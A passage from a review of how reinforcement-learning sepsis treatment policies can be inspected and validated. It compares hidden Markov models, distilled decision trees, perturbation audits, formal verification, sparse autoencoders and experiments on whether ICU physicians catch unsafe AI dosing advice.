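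The trial is limited as evidence about vasopressors because it concerned glucose, the timing of decisions did not depend on how ill the patients were, and the algorithms were all model-free. Frost and colleagues did not test an HMM. Evidence from sepsis is similar but less dramatic. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours. One-hour and two-hour steps produced the best and most stable policies overall, but the pattern varied with the training method.

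Another solution is to keep the original times. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, proposed a framework for decisions at irregular intervals, and Frost and colleagues used one of the same kind. The training target becomes

$$r+\gamma^{\Delta t}\,V(s'),$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time until the next decision, $r$ the reward collected in the meantime and $V(s')$ the value of the patient's next condition. A decision that lasts two hours then counts as one long decision instead of twelve short ones. The HMM in *POPCORN* assumes equal steps, so it would need a different transition model, with probabilities that depend on the time elapsed.

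### Would emission plots show these errors?

None of these audits examined an HMM's emission distributions, so we can only infer what plots of them would have shown. A severe timing error should be visible to a clinician. If most vasopressor treatments seemed to come before the fall in blood pressure that prompted them, the curves for treated patients could lie below those for untreated patients.

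She might well misread the cause, though, because confounding by indication can lower the treated curves in the same way. Correcting for confounding requires a better measure of severity in the model, while fixing a timing error requires correct times or shorter windows. One way to tell the two problems apart would be to refit the model with shorter windows and see whether the drug effect changes sharply. A more direct way would be to look at the original readings in the minutes around the start of treatment, as the intensivist did with the flagged transitions. The emission plots don't show the original times or the order of events within a window.

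A moderate timing error would be harder to notice. Suppose a vasopressor really raises MAP by 8 mmHg, but 30 per cent of the treatments are misaligned and seem to lower it by 5. The average effect in the data is then 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 5 = 4.1 mmHg. That estimate has the right direction and a believable size, so a clinician would probably accept it.

A single error would be practically invisible in an averaged curve. If one MAP reading of 70 mmHg is recorded as 40 in a curve based on 600 hours, the average falls by 0.05 mmHg. Influence analysis found such a reading because it measured the effect on the policy's estimated value, where that reading mattered far more.

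The AI Clinician's faults with discharge would not appear in emission plots, because they are in the transitions. Transitions are easier to check in a small model. An HMM with five states, 20 treatments and an end state for discharge would have 100 discharge probabilities, and a clinician could see at once if patients on the highest vasopressor dose were likely to be discharged within the hour. The AI Clinician has 18,750 pairings of cluster and treatment, too many to read without a program to sort them. But the small model could still pass a check of its average length of stay, as the AI Clinician did, while discharging many patients too soon. Neither table would show that a patient had lung cancer, which Ji and colleagues learned from his medical notes.

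## Testing deep policies from the outside

A deep Q-network has no emission distributions to plot, but researchers can give it any patient record and see which treatment it recommends. They can do this thousands of times, change one measurement at a time, or combine the recommendations with a separate model of how patients respond. None of this requires understanding the network's weights. Most of the studies that test sepsis policies in these ways are newer than *POPCORN*, so the claim that only a white box allows such checks should be reconsidered.

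### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a flow chart of questions, such as whether MAP is below 62 mmHg, that ends in a recommendation. To distil a policy into a tree, researchers run the network on many patient records and fit the tree to its recommendations. Lan, Yu and Charles did this in *From Black Box to Bedside* (2025), using deep Q-networks trained on records of sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. The trees were shallow enough for a person to read and disagreed with the network on at most two decisions per 1,000 (a fidelity of at least 0.998).

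Such a tree shows a clinician nearly the whole policy, at least for patients like those in the records, but the exceptions could still matter. Suppose the tree and the network disagree in 20 of 10,000 decisions, and all 20 are among the 50 in which the network recommends the highest doses of both fluid and vasopressor. Fidelity is then 0.998, but the tree differs from the network on 40 per cent of the network's most aggressive recommendations.

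A tree with five levels of yes-or-no questions has at most 32 endpoints. If a tree of about that size can reproduce the network's recommendations, the network has learned a fairly simple rule, no matter how many weights it has.

Lan and colleagues also raised agreement with clinicians from 0.231 to 0.906 by adding behaviour cloning to the network's training, which penalises departures from the clinicians' choices. The trees did not contribute to this increase. Because the penalty is designed to produce agreement, high agreement is not independent evidence that the policy makes medical sense.

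Agreement makes a policy easier to evaluate. If agreement were independent from one decision to the next, the original network would match all 13 decisions in a stay for about one patient in 190 million, while the cloned network would do so for 28 per cent of patients. Lan and colleagues report that cloning did not lower the policy's estimated value, but such comparisons are fragile. In more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset, reported in *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) found that the performance of RL algorithms can change significantly with the evaluation metric and how researchers set up the problem.

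Even a decision tree that copies the policy perfectly leaves out how the patient will respond. Suppose one of its rules assigns a low vasopressor dose to patients with a MAP below 62 mmHg and a lactate above 3. An intensivist can compare this rule with a guideline, but she cannot tell from it whether to expect the patient's pressure to rise to 70 or stay at 58, because the network never calculated either number.

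The tree may not show the network's estimate of the patient's prospects. A network that scores a low dose at 9.8 and a high dose at 9.1 makes the same recommendation as one that scores them at 2.8 and 2.1. Lan and colleagues tried three distillation methods, one of which fits the tree to these scores instead of the recommendations and would reveal the difference.

### Changing the measurements

A perturbation audit changes a patient's measurements and compares the policy's response with medical knowledge. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) propose three such tests, which they call the Counterfactual Clinical Audit. They applied the tests to two policies built on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Both policies use up to six four-hour windows of patient data to recommend doses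 of fluid and vasopressor. MedDT was trained to imitate clinicians' doses, and its input includes the patient's earlier treatments. HCT-RL was trained by reinforcement learning and uses only the patient's measurements.

MedDT scored better than HCT-RL on conventional evaluation measures. Its average squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its value estimated by fitted Q-evaluation was slightly higher (65.29 compared with 63.43).

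The lactate audit gave the opposite ranking. Ren and Liao set lactate to the same level in every window of each test patient's record and left everything else unchanged. They did this for 15 levels, from two standard deviations below average to five above, and averaged the recommended treatment over all patients. Guidelines use lactate to guide resuscitation, so treatment should increase with it. HCT-RL's treatment rose steadily, by about 10 per cent in total. MedDT's fell by about 15 per cent at moderate to high levels and partly recovered at the extremes.

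Ren and Liao attribute MedDT's tendency to treat less as lactate rises to the way clinicians treat dying patients. Lactate is often very high near the end of life, when doctors may withdraw treatment to keep the patient comfortable. The records do not label these decisions, so a model that imitates the records can learn the same pattern. This explanation is plausible, but the study does not isolate it as the cause. The two policies differ in their inputs, training and use of estimated values, any of which could explain their different responses. Retraining MedDT without the patients who moved to comfort care would be a better test, if researchers could identify those patients from the notes.

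The abstract describes MedDT's response as a reduction in vasopressors. In fact, the lactate audit measured the combined size of the two doses,

$$\sqrt{f^2+v^2},$$

where $f$ is the fluid dose and $v$ the vasopressor dose. If a policy changes from $f=3$ and $v=4$ to $f=0$ and $v=4.5$, this measure falls from 5 to 4.5 although the vasopressor dose has risen. The audit therefore shows that MedDT recommended less treatment overall, but not which of the two treatments it reduced.

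The audit also measures only the direction of the response. HCT-RL's 10 per cent increase gave a perfect rank correlation of 1, and an increase of 0.1 per cent would have given the same result. Some of the altered patients are implausible. Someone whose lactate has been five standard deviations above average for a day would rarely have otherwise unremarkable measurements, so a network's output for such a patient may be a poor guide to its advice for real ones. Ren and Liao acknowledge that their method assumes measurements can change independently.

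Another of their audits partly avoids this problem and looks at vasopressors alone. It lowers MAP in ten steps, first by itself and then together with a rising heart rate and lactate, as in worsening shock. The recommended dose should rise faster in the second case. Ren and Liao fit a straight line to each set of doses and compare the slopes:

$$\Delta=|\beta_{\text{shock}}|-|\beta_{\text{MAP only}}|.$$

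HCT-RL had a positive difference in both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. MedDT's difference was close to zero in MIMIC-III and negative in MIMIC-IV, where it recommended less vasopressor for patients in worsening shock than for those with low blood pressure alone. The formula doesn't account for the sign of the slopes, so a policy that cut vasopressors sharply as shock worsened could also have a positive difference. Readers therefore need the plotted doses to interpret the score.

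The remaining audit adds random noise to creatinine, which Ren and Liao treat as irrelevant to the doses. Over five training runs in MIMIC-III, the noise changed MedDT's recommendations by 0.060 on average and HCT-RL's by 0.032. A smaller change may not be better, because creatinine reflects kidney function, which affects how much fluid a patient can tolerate. A policy that gave everyone the same dose would also pass this audit perfectly.

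Ren and Liao recommend their audits as a necessary screen, though one that cannot show whether a policy benefits patients. Researchers could run the same tests on an HMM's policy. If its doses fell as lactate rose, they could look for the cause in the emission distributions, the transition table or the alpha-vectors. With MedDT, they can see the faulty response but have no comparable set of components to check for its cause.

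### Proofs about a modelled patient

An audit tests a limited number of altered records, whereas formal verification calculates the probability of an event over every course a model allows. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, applied this approach to a neural network that recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor.

COOL-MC needs a patient model with a finite number of states and a table of transition probabilities. It starts where patients enter the model, runs the policy network to get a treatment, and adds every state that treatment could lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none are left. Because the policy fixes the treatment in every state, the result is a Markov chain, and a program called a model checker can compute probabilities from it.

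Gross gives a small example. A treatment leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to an intermediate state with probability 0.7. In the intermediate state, the same treatment leads to survival with probability 0.8 and to death otherwise. The probability of survival is

$$0.3+0.7\times 0.8=0.86.$$

A simulation of 1,000 patients would estimate this figure with a standard error of about one percentage point. The model checker computes it exactly, and can do so for hundreds of states.

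It can also be used for more specific questions, because COOL-MC labels each state with clinical conditions, such as a SOFA score in the top quarter. Gross found that no policy could reduce the chance of reaching such a state below 44 per cent in this model. Under the trained policy, 21.6 per cent of patients survive without ever receiving treatment, 54.1 per cent receive the maximum fluid dose without a vasopressor at some point, and 10.3 per cent receive the maximum dose of both. A clinician could use the same method to check how often the policy withholds vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure.

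The policy's survival probability was 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve in the model. This was expected because Gross first trained the network to copy an optimal policy that the model checker had computed. During further training, a safety mechanism replaced every suboptimal treatment with an optimal one.

All these probabilities refer to ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment that Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built from about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III. It has 716 states and uses the same kind of clusters and transition table as the AI Clinician. Gross added one more state as a common starting point.

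A proof based on ICU-Sepsis cannot be used to identify a harmful dose that clinicians rarely gave. If clinicians used a treatment fewer than about 20 times in a state, there are too few cases to estimate its effect, so Choudhary and colleagues assigned it the average effect of the more common treatments. Suppose clinicians regularly used two treatments in some state, and 90 per cent of patients survived after one and 70 per cent after the other. The model then assigns 80 per cent survival to each of the other 23 treatments, even if one of them is a dangerous overdose. In ICU-Sepsis, a policy that picks treatments at random has the same survival probability as the clinicians' policy, 0.78.

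The estimates for the common treatments are uncertain too, and an optimal policy, like the AI Clinician's, tends to pick treatments that did well in the data by chance. If ten treatments each had 20 patients and a true survival rate of 80 per cent, the highest observed rate would average about 93 per cent. Chance may therefore explain some of the gap between the clinicians' 0.78 and the optimal 0.88, and confounding by indication may explain more of it. The model checker's arithmetic is exact, but it treats every estimated transition probability as correct.

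The model may also get the course of illness wrong, since simulated stays under the clinicians' own policy last 9.22 steps on average, compared with 13.27 in the data. Ji and colleagues found that the AI Clinician's model, on which ICU-Sepsis is based, discharged many patients too early.

Even with perfect transition probabilities, the proof would cover only the average measurements of each cluster, while the network accepts any combination of 47 measurements. A patient who differs slightly from the average might get a different recommendation. Gross notes the loss of clinical detail, and Choudhary and colleagues say that nobody should use ICU-Sepsis to guide medical practice. COOL-MC is also limited to policies that depend only on the current state. The policy in *POPCORN* depends on a belief built up from the patient's history, so checking it would require a larger model that includes that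 history.

### Which measurements matter, and explanations in words

Feature attribution ranks a network's inputs by their influence on its output. Gross shuffled the values of one measurement at a time between patients and counted how often the recommendation changed. The fluid dose from the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4 per cent of states. Removing it from the network also reduced survival in the model more than removing any other input did.

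Both tests intervene on the network, so they are good evidence that the policy depends on this input. Gross suggests that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. But, as with the AI Clinician's ranking, an input's importance does not show how the network uses it. Since the network learned from only 716 average patients, it may partly use the previous dose to tell them apart. A distilled tree or a perturbation audit could show whether a higher previous dose makes the network recommend more or less fluid.

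Explanations in words are easier to read, but their connection to the policy can be very weak. Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, use a language model to write a reason for each recommendation. It receives the patient's measurements, the chosen treatment and passages from a collection of expert texts on sepsis, but nothing about how the policy made its choice. One published example gives low blood pressure and high lactate as the reason for a vasopressor, which is a good medical reason. But the language model could have written the same sentence from the same information if the policy had chosen the vasopressor only because the patient received one four hours earlier.

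The system also provides attention weights, which show how strongly part of the network emphasises each measurement. These weights come from the reinforcement learning policy, but two other models can override that policy if they predict with enough confidence that the patient needs fluid or a vasopressor, in which case the attention plot may explain a recommendation that the system did not make. The researchers also ranked the measurements by training XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict treatments from them. Ethnicity ranked above systolic blood pressure. A clinician would want to know this, but it appears in neither of the two published explanations.

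Kumar and colleagues call the explanations clinically sound but did not test whether the explanations reflect the policy. One simple test would be to have the language model explain a treatment that the policy had rejected. If the explanation were just as convincing, the model's explanations would be evidence about its medical knowledge and not about the policy.

### Reading a network's internal features

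Some researchers look inside the network for clinical concepts that might serve the same purpose as an HMM's states. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the first network's internal values into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope each feature represents something a person can name.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) examined a 14.5-million-parameter transformer that predicts the next event in a patient's record. They converted 384 internal numbers into 3,072 features, with 16 active at once. One feature responded to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, together with a high white blood cell count, and was the strongest single predictor of death. Another responded to three types of sedative that patients on ventilators often receive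 together.

These features are as easy to name as many HMM states, but they are unstable. When the researchers trained the autoencoder three times from different random starts, only 21 per cent of the features recurred. They advise readers to treat individual features as illustrations. Restarting an HMM can also produce different states, but there are only five states to compare, rather than thousands of features.

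Sainsbury and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the features. Warfarin, a blood thinner, raises a laboratory value called INR, and the model reproduces this effect. If certain features represent high INR, switching them off should weaken the effect. In three of four experiments, switching off or weakening these features changed the effect more than doing the same to random features on average, but the difference was never larger than chance could explain. The features also lost information. Using data from the first 48 hours in MIMIC-IV, they predicted death with an AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.914 for the original internal numbers and 0.864 for a simple count of recorded events.

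*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different design that builds time into the features. Each of its 1,280 features has a short list of measurements and is active in up to four periods. This is closer to how a doctor might describe an episode of illness than a separate score for every reading. To check whether the features matter to the prediction, the researchers removed the most important events from the record and measured how much the prediction changed. Their method did better than the alternatives on four of the five networks they tested.

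Four clinicians rated the features as clinically plausible, with average scores between 4.07 and 4.40. However, a language model wrote the features' names and descriptions, and the training procedure encouraged each feature to draw on a single organ system, so some of the plausibility came from the method rather than the network under study.

Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIL-UKB*, catalogued 7,712 features of a model of long-term disease histories and found both clinical patterns and artefacts of how hospitals keep records. Finding such artefacts helps researchers see when a model relies on something other than the patient's health.

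All three groups studied models that predict events or represent disease histories, not treatment policies. Whether a Q-network contains comparable features is not yet known. Its training does less to encourage them, because it requires only the expected reward of each treatment, and two very different patients can have the same expected rewards.

### Modelling the clinicians instead

Another way to avoid the problem is to use a readable policy from the start. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) fit decision trees to clinicians' choices. Each endpoint of a tree groups patients whom clinicians treated similarly and gives the proportion who received each treatment. The simplest policy recommends the most common treatment in the patient's group. Unlike a distilled tree, this tree is the policy itself, so it doesn't need to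 be checked for fidelity to a hidden network.

The trees lost little accuracy. In data from 11,482 sepsis patients, a single tree predicted clinicians' choices with an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.881 for a recurrent neural network that read the whole history. For rheumatoid arthritis, three trees that separately predict the first treatment, whether the patient will switch, and the new treatment together did better than the network (0.949 against 0.918). *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2025) found that readable sequence models performed about as well as black-box ones in four clinical tasks.

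The bigger advantage is in evaluation. Matsson and colleagues split the sepsis data 50 times and used importance sampling to estimate the value of several policies on about 2,297 test patients. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death, so each value corresponds to a survival rate.

| Sepsis policy | Estimated value | Equivalent survival (%) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' actual treatment | 71.6 | 85.8 | 2,297 |
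| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 87.1 | 64.1 |
| One of the three most common treatments | 75.1 | 87.6 | 628.9 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, which stays close to the data | 83.0 | 91.5 | 19.3 |
| Deep Q-network | 89.3 | 94.7 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 99.0 | 1.6 |

Random treatment has the highest estimated value, an absurd result whose effective sample size is too small for the estimate to be reliable. The deep Q-network's effective sample size is just as small. The policy that chooses among the three most common treatments has a much larger one, but its estimated survival rate is less than two percentage points higher than the clinicians'.

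That small advantage may come from confounding. Clinicians often depart from the usual treatment when a patient has an unusual problem, and the records may not show that problem. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that such confounders may be present.

A tree that predicts clinicians' choices also reproduces their habits, including the withdrawal of treatment from dying patients, but an intensivist could see this habit in the tree. If an endpoint had very high lactate and "no treatment" as the most common choice, she would ask whether those patients were in comfort care. She still couldn't use the tree to predict their next blood pressure, because it predicts only what clinicians do.

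These methods weaken the claim that deep RL cannot be checked, but mainly for its recommendations. To get predictions they can check, researchers have to add a patient model or train a deep network to forecast measurements. A deep network's internal features are not yet a dependable substitute for a hidden Markov model's short list of states.

| Method | Patient states | Predictions for the patient | Recommendations |
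|---|---|---|---|
| HMM of Futoma and colleagues | Five states with expected measurements | Measurements after each treatment | Visible, but hard to trace through the alpha-vectors |
| Distilled tree of Lan and colleagues | Only groups that get the same advice | None | Nearly the whole policy as readable rules |
| Perturbation audit of Ren and Liao | None | None | Average response to changed measurements |
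| COOL-MC, as used by Gross | 716 clusters from ICU-Sepsis | Exact probabilities for ICU-Sepsis, not for real patients | Treatment for each cluster's average patient |
| Feature attribution | None | None | Which inputs matter, but not how |
| Generated explanations of Kumar and colleagues | None | None from the policy | A medical justification that may not be the policy's reason |
| Sparse autoencoders of Sainsbury and colleagues and Yeo and colleagues | Many nameable features, with low stability where tested | The original model's own predictions | Not tested on treatment policies |
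| Behaviour trees of Matsson and colleagues | Groups that clinicians treat similarly | None | The whole policy |
| Roll-outs, as used by Ji and colleagues | Those of the added patient model | Simulated courses from that model | Shown beside a real patient's treatment |
| Influence analysis of Gottesman and colleagues | None | None | None, but finds records that distort the policy's estimated value |
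| Deep world models | Unnamed internal numbers | Forecasts of measurements | Come from a separate policy |

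## Experiments on how well clinicians judge models and their advice

A clinician checking a model for plausibility can accept a wrong model or reject a right one. An experiment therefore has to include both good and bad examples, because a clinician who rejects everything will catch every mistake and still be no help. Researchers have run such experiments on treatment advice, but for hidden states they have mostly asked clinicians for their opinions.

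Allam, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2021) write in *Analyzing Patient Trajectories With Artificial Intelligence* that hidden states make a model easier to interpret because they can match established clinical terms, such as abstinence, moderate drinking and heavy drinking in the treatment of alcoholism. This expectation is reasonable, but their review does not test it.

### Opinions of hidden states

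Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, used an input-output HMM to describe how doctors decide whether to order an MRI scan for patients who may have Alzheimer's disease. The model has three states: normal function, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. Its belief is a point in a triangle with one state at each corner, and the point moves after every visit. Each possible decision $a$ has its own point $\mu_a$, and the doctor tends to choose the decision whose point is nearest to the belief $b$:

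$$\pi(a\mid b)=\frac{e^{-\eta\lVert b-\mu_a\rVert^2}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-\eta\lVert b-\mu_{a'}\rVert^2}}.$$

A larger $\eta$ makes the choice more predictable. A decision boundary runs halfway between the points for "scan" and "no scan", and on it the doctor is equally likely to choose either.

Nine clinicians from four countries compared ways of displaying one patient's history, without knowing which one the researchers had developed. All nine thought the path through the triangle expressed a given hypothesis about the patient more readily than a list of tests and results. Seven also preferred the decision boundary to a table of rewards as a description of the doctors' policy. If all nine had chosen at random, seven or more would have preferred the boundary 9 per cent of the time.

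These are preferences, and they reveal little about whether clinicians can detect errors. For example, one clinician rejected the hypothesis that an MRI scan had made the diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment apparent, because the patient's score on a dementia scale had already worsened and, under guidelines, MRI is used mainly to rule out other causes. The same clinician chose the triangle as the best illustration of the false hypothesis and added, "I really like the triangles", so the reply counts in the triangle's favour in the survey results. Another clinician found the triangle the clearest of the three displays but also the one with the least actual data.

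The objection about MRI also applies to Hüyük and colleagues' estimate that 6.5 per cent of patients had a belated diagnosis. They counted a diagnosis as belated if doctors skipped a scan that the model predicted and a later scan then raised the model's certainty to at least 90 per cent. If doctors order scans to exclude other diseases, a skipped scan is weaker evidence of delay.

A display of beliefs can also mislead because it is unclear whose beliefs they are. In one of the study's simulations, a doctor thinks that a test misses 20 per cent of sick patients, when in fact it misses 40 per cent. The test also gives a false alarm in 40 per cent of healthy patients. Starting from even odds, the doctor usually declares a patient healthy after two negative results. By the doctor's own figures, the probability that the patient is healthy is then

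$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2+0.2^2}=0.90,$$

but with the true error rate it is $0.6^2/(0.6^2+0.4^2)=0.69$. A model that first learns how the test really behaves concludes that the doctor is content with about 70 per cent certainty. The method of Hüyük and colleagues, which learns the doctor's beliefs and decisions together, recovers the 90 per cent. Both models are readable and predict the same decision. A clinician who saw only the first would think the doctor careless, when the doctor is actually misinformed about the test.

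In *POETREE*, Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) asked five British clinicians to score how well they could understand four models of the same MRI decisions. The table lists their scores alongside each model's accuracy in predicting whether doctors ordered a scan.

| Model | Understandability (out of 10) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree that ignores the patient's history | 9.3 | 0.53 |
| Decision tree that changes with the patient's history | 8.3 | 0.62 |
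| Beliefs with a decision boundary | 7.3 | 0.44 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.3 | 0.59 |

The clinicians gave the highest score to a model that predicts barely better than guessing. They also gave a respectable score to the belief model, which did worse than guessing in this comparison. (Hüyük and colleagues had measured an AUC of 0.60 for it on nearly the same data.) The scores therefore measure how easy a model is to follow rather than how well it describes the doctors. Familiarity may have raised the trees' scores, since the clinicians said that a flow chart was closest to their own approach. They criticised the triangle because patients fall on a continuum of severity, and because it hides the usual progression from normal function through mild impairment to dementia. They also found it unclear how test results moved a patient through the triangle.

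The interviews in *DPVis* come closer to a test of inspection. In workshops over a year, clinical researchers explored an 11-state HMM of type 1 diabetes, fitted to records of 559 people, using a visualisation tool that two of the tool's developers operated for them. The states differ mainly in which autoantibodies are present. These antibodies against the body's own tissue usually appear before the disease. The researchers noticed 11 people whose records began and ended in a state without autoantibodies, although all 11 had developed diabetes. They suspected either a measurement error at the last visit or a form of the disease that the data did not capture, and asked for more information.

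The researchers discovered this oddity by comparing the states with a diagnosis that the model had not used. But nobody had planted faults in the model, so we can't know how many they missed. The nine who gave interviews were also unusually well prepared. Most had at least ten years of research experience, and all had some knowledge of HMMs. An intensivist treating a deteriorating patient could not prepare through a year of workshops. Even among the nine, one said that "states seem like black boxes" without the tool, and another warned that the tool might mislead people who did not know the algorithm.

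### Whether readers notice mistakes

Research outside medicine gives reason to doubt that seeing how a model works helps people find its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which about 3,800 lay participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some saw the formula's weights and others saw only its predictions. People who saw the weights of a short formula were better at predicting its price estimates. But seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the formula's large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because there was too much information to take in. The formulas had two or eight inputs, while the HMM in *POPCORN* has 900 emission curves. Intensivists may do better, since they know far more about blood pressure than lay people do about apartment prices,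 but these experiments cannot show this.

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether topic models make sense to people without relying on opinions. These models group the words in a collection of documents into topics. Participants saw five typical words from one topic and had to pick out a sixth that did not belong. This is easy if the topic is coherent, just as "apple" stands out among five animals. Models that fitted new documents better sometimes had topics that made less sense to people.

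The same idea could be adapted to HMM states, though the following test is only a proposal. Researchers would choose five patient-hours that the model assigns to one state with high probability and add an intruder from another state. A clinician would see the recorded measurements for all six hours, in ordinary units, and try to pick the intruder. All six hours should follow the same treatment, because a different drug dose might reveal the intruder. They should also come from patients whose records were not used to fit the model. A clinician who guessed would find about 8 intruders in 50 attempts, and would find 15 or more only about 1 per cent of the time.

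Such a test would expose states that overlap on every measurement, while missing states that are distinct but wrong. For example, the value-only model in the hypotension study might do very well because its states are far apart, even though its forecasts were absurd.

A stricter test would plant errors in the model. Researchers could simulate patients whose mean arterial pressure (MAP) rises by 8 mmHg after a vasopressor, then show some clinicians a correct model and others an altered one. One altered model might have the drug lower MAP by 6 mmHg, and another might have it raise MAP by only 2.3 mmHg, which would be harder to detect. Comparing how often clinicians reject altered models and correct ones would measure how well they can inspect an HMM.

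### Doctors with good and bad advice

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed fluids and vasopressors for 16 patients described on a computer. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a recommendation from the AI Clinician, or an AI Clinician recommendation with an explanation listing the measurements that had influenced it most. Recommendations without an explanation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and those with one by 85, so the explanation added no influence. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than others did, and several doctors commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

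None of the advice was deliberately wrong, so the experiment measured how much the advice influenced clinicians, not how well they detected errors. However, Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10 per cent correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians detect unsafe treatment recommendations. The researchers put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses before seeing a recommendation. The researchers had written the recommendations but presented them as the output of an AI system. Four were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme overdoses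 or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation sharply increased vasopressors for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

The physicians would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92 per cent for unsafe advice, but that figure also includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion. The 29 per cent does not include them, so 83 per cent is the fairer figure to compare it with.

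The usefulness of this performance depends on how often the advice is unsafe. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are unsafe. At the rates in the experiment, physicians would stop 83 of the unsafe ones and let 17 through. They would also stop 261 of the 900 safe ones, so about three-quarters of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. They might be right to stop some of these, since a safe dose is not always the best one.

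The experiment probably made errors easier to catch than they would be in practice, because the unsafe doses were extreme, there was no time pressure, and each physician had already chosen a dose to compare with the advice. Smaller errors would be hard to tell from ordinary differences of opinion. Among the 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data, the first choice of fluid dose differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 millilitres an hour, so a recommendation that was wrong by 100 would not stand out.

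*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports how often each physician's gaze settled on different parts of the room. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. The screen also displayed four explanations: how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, the predicted change in mortality, the most important measurements and the most influential past patients. These drew 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had only 19 physicians and could easily have missed a real difference, but it gives no sign that they caught unsafe advice by studying the explanations. They also didn't look back more at the monitor or the chart when the advice was unsafe.

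Unlike the four explanations, an HMM's display would describe the patient's condition and expected blood pressure. Physicians might use this information more, but neither study tested that.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, observed 24 intensive care clinicians making decisions about real sepsis cases with AI recommendations. The clinicians sometimes ignored or trusted the advice outright, but they often followed one part and rejected or delayed another, which the researchers call negotiation. For instance, a clinician might start the recommended vasopressor but wait for a new lactate result before giving more fluid. Explanations generally increased clinicians' confidence in the AI, which helps only if the advice is sound.

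A larger experiment suggests that clinicians can improve on bad advice by negotiating with it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original clinicians' decisions overall, but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then asked 228 American critical care physicians to make six complex decisions with one of three types of advice. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent if they had always followed the advice.

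Physicians who received less prescriptive advice did worse, at 42.9 per cent. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a definite but weak recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. An HMM display that showed the belief and the emission distributions, but no recommended dose, would also leave more of the reasoning to the physician. It might be easier to defend than a bare recommendation and still lead to worse decisions. The comparisons do not show how the physicians would have done without any advice.

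### Readable models or rigorous validation

These experiments bear on a dispute about medical AI. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model it explains, because it could then replace the model. She also argues that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful variables. The decision trees in *POETREE* and those of Matsson, Litman and Johansson support the second claim, since they predicted clinicians' choices about as well as neural networks did.

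Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, also distrust post hoc explanations, but draw a different conclusion. They argue that current methods cannot reliably justify a decision about an individual patient, and that doctors should rely on thorough validation instead. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials showed a benefit, even though nobody fully understands how the drugs work.

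Those who agree with Rudin can reply that validation is only as good as the data, and that a standard evaluation missed the timing errors that Frost, Vaidya and Harris studied. A person who reads the model or the records has at least a chance of noticing such an error. Those who disagree can answer that readers can miss errors too, as they did in the apartment experiments.

Researchers can check a program that diagnoses skin cancer against biopsy results before anyone uses it, but a vasopressor policy has no such reference, and off-policy estimates are a weak substitute. Convincing validation of a treatment policy therefore requires a prospective study, and someone has to decide which policies are safe enough to enter one. Inspection can help with that decision even if it finds only gross errors, but it is a poor reason to skip the study.

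### From the simulator to the patient

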